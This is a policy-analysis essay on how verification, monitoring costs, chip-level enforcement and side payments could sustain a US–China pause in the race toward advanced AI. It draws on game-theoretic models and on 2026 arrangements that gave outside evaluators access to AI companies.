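A government close to a decisive advantage in AI would be the rising side, and its rival might fear that nothing would hold that government to its promises after the breakthrough. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, and that threat relies on this fear.

Experts disagree about how likely an attack is. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival would soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Fearon, in his chapter, doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks, would make it possible to neutralise a deterrent. An attacker would have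 to destroy almost all of an opponent's nuclear weapons at once without rehearsing under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons.

If Fearon is right that a war between nuclear powers would still destroy far more than half of what they were fighting over, then in Powell's model no shift in power would justify starting one. But if wrecking a rival's data centres destroyed only 5 percent of the benefits, a shift of just over 5 percentage points would justify doing it. The model probably exaggerates the temptation, since it assumes that a fight settles the matter for good, whereas a rival can rebuild a data centre. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that a government may be able to hide its part in a cyberattack or an assassination, which makes the threat of retaliation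 less convincing.

He also argues that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, therefore set out the variables that the risk of a preventive attack depends on. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is.

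RAND also ran exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for policy experts, because persuading leaders that AI will be extremely powerful may make them more willing to attack. A verifier that confirmed a rival's progress could have the same effect.

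### From a promise to a warning

Verification can help if the two sides agree to stop the shift in power instead of trying to limit what the stronger side does afterwards. Suppose the rising side in the two-period example can grow stronger only by breaking a pause in AI development. If it keeps to the pause, the odds stay at 75 to 25, and the two sides can divide the benefits 70–30 every year, which gives the rising side 30 in total.

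If it cheats for a year without being caught, it keeps its 6 from this year and can then demand 48, for a total of 54. If its rival finds out in time, the rival can attack while the odds still favour it, leaving the cheat with 6 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 80 = 22. The rival would do so, because attacking in time is worth 48 to it and waiting is worth only 32. The cheat therefore gains 24 if it succeeds and loses 8 if it fails, so a 75 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter it.

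A report that arrives a year late is almost useless, because by then the declining side can only accept 32 or fight for 16. Verification helps here by dividing one long promise into many short ones. The declining side then has to trust its rival only for as long as it would take to notice cheating and respond. It could respond by resuming its own development rather than by attacking. The time it has to respond is the response window.

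### An agreement with a clock

Gan calculates how the response window changes during a pause. In his calculation, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It does its own research and also learns from the leader, which closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from learning from the leader. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to learn and must rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap with a leader that has stopped.

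But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later in the pause can therefore do its own research faster. After 24 months of full compliance, the gap in capability is the same as at the start, but the follower could close it in 5.74 months.

The shorter the window, the more monitoring is needed to give the same chance of detection within it. Gan treats detection as a random event whose monthly rate depends on how much the countries spend on monitoring. In his example, each country will spend at most 1.5.

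| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Value of cooperation after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window shrinks to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. If monitoring cost half as much, they could cooperate until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a cheater to catch up before it ended. At twice the original cost, they couldn't cooperate even at the start.

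An AI intermediary could therefore extend an agreement by making monitoring cheaper. Gan suggests that the follower could also extend it by matching the leader's safety research during the pause and letting inspectors verify the work. This makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, which moves the last date from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The countries could also limit their purchases of new chips, since the window shrinks only because computing power grows. Gan takes that growth as given. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

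Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement to begin at the original cost of monitoring. Halving that cost would make an agreement possible, because 3.45 months would then be enough.

These dates shouldn't be read as forecasts. Gan chose the values each country places on survival and control, and took the six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the growth of computing power, but barely changes if AI progresses at half the assumed speed. The AI Futures Project's plan calls for a five-year pause, far longer than any of the periods above.

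Gan also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it. But in his simulation, a leader that waited out all 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. In that case, the follower gains from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead.

The model's monitoring cost includes money and staff but not the exposure of secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If this exposure harmed each country as much as the monitoring cost it, the total burden would double and the two countries could never reach an agreement. An intermediary that protected secrets might therefore matter more than one that only saved money.

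### What happens after a violation

The leader's threat to resume development deters cheating only if the leader would carry it out. In Gan's example, restarting recovers strategic value worth 1.2, more than the 0.8 lost to spending and added risk, so the leader restarts. But Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower get ahead than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating.

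Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to resume racing becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original cost of monitoring, the two countries can then cooperate only until month 10.4. The danger that makes a pause most attractive can therefore make it hard to enforce, at least when the only punishment is to resume racing. A smaller penalty, such as losing access to imported chips, might be more credible.

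A finding can also start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Gan assumes that every finding is true. If an intermediary raised a false alarm in 1 percent of months, the chance of at least one in the first 18 months would be about 17 percent. A government that responded to each alarm by restarting would give its rival a real reason to restart too.

Checking an alarm before acting on it is an obvious precaution, but the response window may be too short. In Gan's model, a one-month delay between a finding and the response moves the last date for cooperation from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Late findings are especially dangerous. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and the leader finds out ten months later, the follower is already ahead. Restarting can no longer preserve the lead, so the leader may see an attack as its only remaining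 option.

The two sides could reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand on a series of responses. An alarm might first lead to an immediate inspection, then to a limited restart that preserves the leader's margin, and to an open race only if the violation continues. Gan's model can't show how well this would work, because a country in the model can't stop advancing once it starts. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of attack.

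### Chips that enforce the rules

An agreement might need fewer punishments if AI chips could block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor to each chip. The processor could report what the chip had done, or enforce agreed rules on what the chip may do next. Tampering would disable the device.

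Enforcement of this kind has an advantage over inspection when power is shifting. An inspector reports a violation after it has begun, when the cheat may already be gaining ground. If a chip blocks the attempt, the balance of power stays the same and the other side has time to investigate. Even a lock that a determined government could eventually break would give the other side more time to respond. With Gan's figures, cooperation could last until about month 26 instead of month 18.9 if a follower first had to spend two months tampering with its chips and inspectors were as likely to notice the tampering as any other cheating.

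Aarne and Petrie don't expect the hardware alone to be enough. A government could secretly make ordinary chips, stockpile old ones or compromise the factory. They recommend overseeing production and testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of a thousand compromised devices. That might expose a large secret training programme, but stealing a finished model could require only one compromised device. Aarne and Petrie also assume that some form of retaliation will deter attacks that inspectors can detect, so enforcement by hardware still depends partly on the threats it was supposed to replace.

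The locks also create a new source of power. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc that designed another's processors could deliberately include a flaw that let it restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. A government might then fear that its rival could switch off its AI systems in a crisis, which would give it a reason to act before the locks were in place. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with two processors, one from each bloc, and shutting the device down if their outputs differ.

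## Would the leader and the laggard both accept verification?

Two blocs would both have to agree before they could put locks on each other's chips, and they would start from unequal positions. The United States is ahead of China in AI, and some American developers are ahead of others. The same inspection can disadvantage the leader and the laggard to very different degrees.

By accepting verification, the leader gives up surprise, because its rival would learn of a breakthrough in time to prepare. Inspectors may also see the methods behind its lead. In return, the leader finds out whether the laggard is secretly catching up, and a better-informed rival may be less likely to attack out of fear. If the deal freezes development, the leader keeps its lead but cannot extend it.

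Verification gives the laggard warning of a breakthrough and perhaps some technical knowledge. But inspectors may prove that the laggard is weaker than its rival thought, and a freeze could leave it permanently behind.

Whether both sides would accept verification depends partly on how long they expect the lead to last. Suppose the leader thinks its lead is secure and expects to win a race 70 percent of the time, while the laggard expects to catch up and win half the time. If each side expects racing to bring losses equal to 5 percent of what is at stake, the leader wants at least 65 percent and the laggard at least 45 percent, so no split satisfies both. If both feared a catastrophe enough to put those losses at 25 percent, the leader would accept 45 percent and the laggard 25 percent. The laggard would then prefer even a 70–30 split in the leader's favor to a race.

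### A moratorium between unequal rivals

Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium on superintelligence also covers a leader and a laggard. The table uses their formulas to extend the earlier results for equal rivals to two wider gaps, again in a winner-take-all race. Each gap is expressed as the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and the harm from losing control is given as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

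| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Trust dilemma | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | Harm below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A leader with a 73 percent chance of winning would join a mutual pause if it judged the harm to be at least 0.4 times the benefit. The laggard would have to judge the harm to be at least 2.8 times the benefit, because a pause leaves it with only a 27 percent chance of winning. An intermediary that confirms both states have paused is most useful in a trust dilemma, but a modest lead greatly narrows the range of harm-to-benefit ratios that produce one.

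If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning, the trust dilemma disappears. When the harm is between 1.4 and 3.6 times the benefit, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races even if it is certain the leader has paused, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Reassurance can't fix it, because the laggard isn't racing out of mistrust.

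Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead might make a moratorium more stable, and a simple calculation with their formulas is consistent with this. Suppose both states know that one of them has the 88 percent chance, and each thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the laggard. A mutual pause is then stable if the harm is at least 0.7 times the benefit, compared with 3.6 times when both know who leads. A state that may be the leader has a good chance of winning safely, and racing would put that chance at risk.

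This one case supports the conjecture, but the United States and China already know roughly who is ahead. They may still be unsure by how much. An intermediary that confirmed the pause without reporting the size of the lead would at least preserve that uncertainty, and a rival sometimes has its own reasons for wanting to preserve it.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

A leader could also reward a laggard for staying out of the race. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard does no research and the leader shares some of its discoveries. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the laggard starts researching or the leader stops sharing, the pact ends for good and they race.

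Both sides can gain from this. The leader is sure to be first to "transformative AI", the breakthrough that ends the race. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Accidents are also less frequent, because only one side tries out new technology and the other copies what has already worked.

In the paper's main example, research costs 1 per period. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a side that has it alone, or 0.45 to each if both have it, so sharing halves the leader's income from it. Each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the final breakthrough, after which the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The pact works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind:

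- If it is one behind, it has a good enough chance of overtaking that it would rather race.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. With other numbers, the workable range can include several gaps.

Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. If the loser of the race lost only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never offer it because it would have too little to fear from a race. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a pact, and if they are worth too much, there is no gap at which both sides would agree to one. AI already earns its developers a great deal of money, which would make such a pact harder to reach.

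Stafford and Trager find that the pact can sometimes survive when one side isn't monitored. A laggard that does secret research can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose the research. Cheating therefore isn't worthwhile if the final breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely enough. When the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share on a fixed schedule instead. But a leader that has had bad luck may have nothing left to share, which looks like cheating to the laggard. An AI intermediary with access to the leader's research records could distinguish bad luck from cheating and save the pact.

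The paper's historical example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet draft dealt only with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without these weapons objected, so the final version also promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. The superpowers agreed to this partly because several of those countries could have built a bomb within a decade. Roughly 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

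The treaty may not be the only reason countries went without nuclear weapons. Some relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, and some studies find that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek a bomb. The political scientist Dane Swango disputes that the United States saw the treaty as a trade. The superpowers already had nuclear weapons, whereas a leader in AI would have to share knowledge before it had won. It would also need to find knowledge that was valuable to the laggard but of little use for building superintelligence.

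### When a laggard gambles

A laggard that expects to lose may deploy a dangerous system in the hope of winning before the leader does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary paper, finds that a laggard does this when it is hostile enough to the leader and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 to both sides, and losing is worth −e, where e is enmity. A laggard that waits is certain to lose. If it gambles, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses. Gambling is better if

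e > d ÷ (w + d)

With a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of disaster, the laggard gambles if its enmity is above 0.4. If poor technology lowers its chance of winning to 5 percent, it gambles only if its enmity is above 0.8.

In the full model, a capable and hostile laggard becomes less reckless if it catches up, so a leader facing such a laggard may be safer with a smaller lead. But a close race is more dangerous if the laggard is moderately hostile or very weak.

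Sharing safety research can backfire for a related reason. Suppose the laggard's enmity is 0.3 and the leader's advice cuts the chance of disaster from 20 to 10 percent. The enmity cutoff for gambling falls from 0.4 to 0.25, so a laggard that would have waited now gambles, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 10 percent. Stafford and colleagues find the same effect in their own model, but only until the technology is safe enough. A leader that shares safety methods should therefore ask for restraint in return and have someone check that the laggard complies.

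### Sharing the gain

Side payments from the leader could keep the laggard from racing while the leader pauses. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning, and the harm from losing control is twice the benefit of winning safely. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the laggard gains about 9 percent of that benefit by racing instead of pausing, while the leader loses about 37 percent of it if the laggard races. Any payment between these amounts would make a mutual pause better for both, provided the leader could confirm that the laggard had paused.

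Payments to the laggard are hard to time, though. A laggard that gets all the money at once can take it and race. If the leader makes regular payments instead, Stafford and Trager show that it keeps advancing until the laggard is no longer a threat, and then it can stop paying. A laggard that expects this will race before that point, and a leader that foresees the race won't start paying. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race. But Stafford and Trager also find cases where only money works.

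Chips would be attractive compensation because China wants them, but they would also help it race. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could let the laggard use its technology without revealing how it works, for example by running its models remotely. The leader could cut off this access if an intermediary found a violation, so the laggard might hesitate to depend on it.

The two sides also have to share the burden of inspections, and equal inspection rights, though easy to defend in public, don't guarantee an equal bargain. Suppose a deal is worth 0.1 to each side, but identical inspections would expose secrets, reducing the leader's payoff by 0.12 and the laggard's by only 0.04. The leader would refuse, even though the deal's total value of 0.2 exceeds the total loss of 0.16. It would accept if the terms gave it 0.14 and the laggard 0.06, which would leave each with a net gain of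 0.02. Here the laggard has to compensate the leader, whereas in the moratorium example the leader compensates the laggard.

Phased access limits how much either side can lose at once. Suppose a government could gain 0.5 by leaving the deal with everything it learned from full access, but only 0.2 by staying. It would then leave. If access came in five stages worth 0.1 each, and its rival's secrets went out of date between stages, it would always do better to stay. If the secrets kept their value, phasing would only delay its departure.

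### What AI companies accepted in 2026

Amodei made his September call for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, leading companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

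Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed about pacing and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Companies would then still be racing to develop those capabilities, but rivals would see less of each other's progress.

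A company gives up much less by endorsing a slowdown than by letting someone inspect it. Anthropic has gone furthest in allowing inspection. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers got company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports. Other evaluators get less access. Those in the lowest of three tiers carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Phased access between rivals might begin in roughly the same way.

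Even so, Anthropic guards its methods. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact any information that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. A leading developer therefore accepted an arrangement much like the one an AI intermediary would offer.

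OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. METR's first alignment assessment will cover only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

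The companies also signed the voluntary White House accord in September, which encourages them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report, notes that the accord left open who would pay the evaluators and how much they would see. The same report says OpenAI fired three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

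These arrangements let each company choose its evaluators and negotiate their access, and none gives a competitor the right to demand an inspection. They show that some leading developers will tolerate a well-informed outsider, but not that they would accept an inspector who could make them stop.

### What Washington and Beijing accepted

The US and Chinese governments have announced a September dialogue on AI, but neither announcement promises access to a laboratory or a data centre. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in that the US one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

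Before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings while the two countries kept competing. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that he and Xi Jinping agreed to some guardrails on 19 November, but gives no terms. It also reports that Washington tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. Also on 19 November, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. One would expect this behavior from a leader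 that thinks its lead will last and doesn't greatly fear a catastrophe.

China's public position is closer to what one would expect of a laggard. In July, Xi promoted open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as cited by Rediff, reported that he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. A laggard has good reason to call for cooperation and shared technology even if it would never admit inspectors, so these statements don't show that Beijing would accept verification.

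### Do the leaders want rules that protect them?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning, as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Rules could also burden smaller rivals more. An evaluation programme that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, but 20 percent from one with $100 million.

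China's state-run *Global Times* made a similar complaint, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The complaint has some basis, because Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on chips and measures to stop Chinese developers from copying American models.

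Amodei replies that Anthropic has long supported regulation, despite accusations of regulatory capture (shaping the rules to suit itself), and has tried to put caution ahead of profit. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. A law would address part of Karpf's objection, since the leading company would no longer set its own pace.

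Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that the charge and the reply could both be true. In it, a leader with an 88 percent chance of winning prefers a mutual pause to racing against a paused rival, even if it thinks losing control would do no extra harm, because the pause protects a victory it already expects. Its support for a mutual pause is therefore weak evidence that it fears a catastrophe. Willingness to pause alone would be better evidence, because the leader would do that only if it thought the harm was at least 1.4 times the benefit. Anthropic started giving METR access before OpenAI had signed its own agreements, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind.

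A leader could also make its proposal more credible by sharing some of its gains from a pause with the laggard. Amodei's terms for China, as reported, include restrictions but no compensation. He has a reason to withhold chips, which would help China race, but the leader could offer something else, such as remote use of its models, in return for a pause that an intermediary could check.
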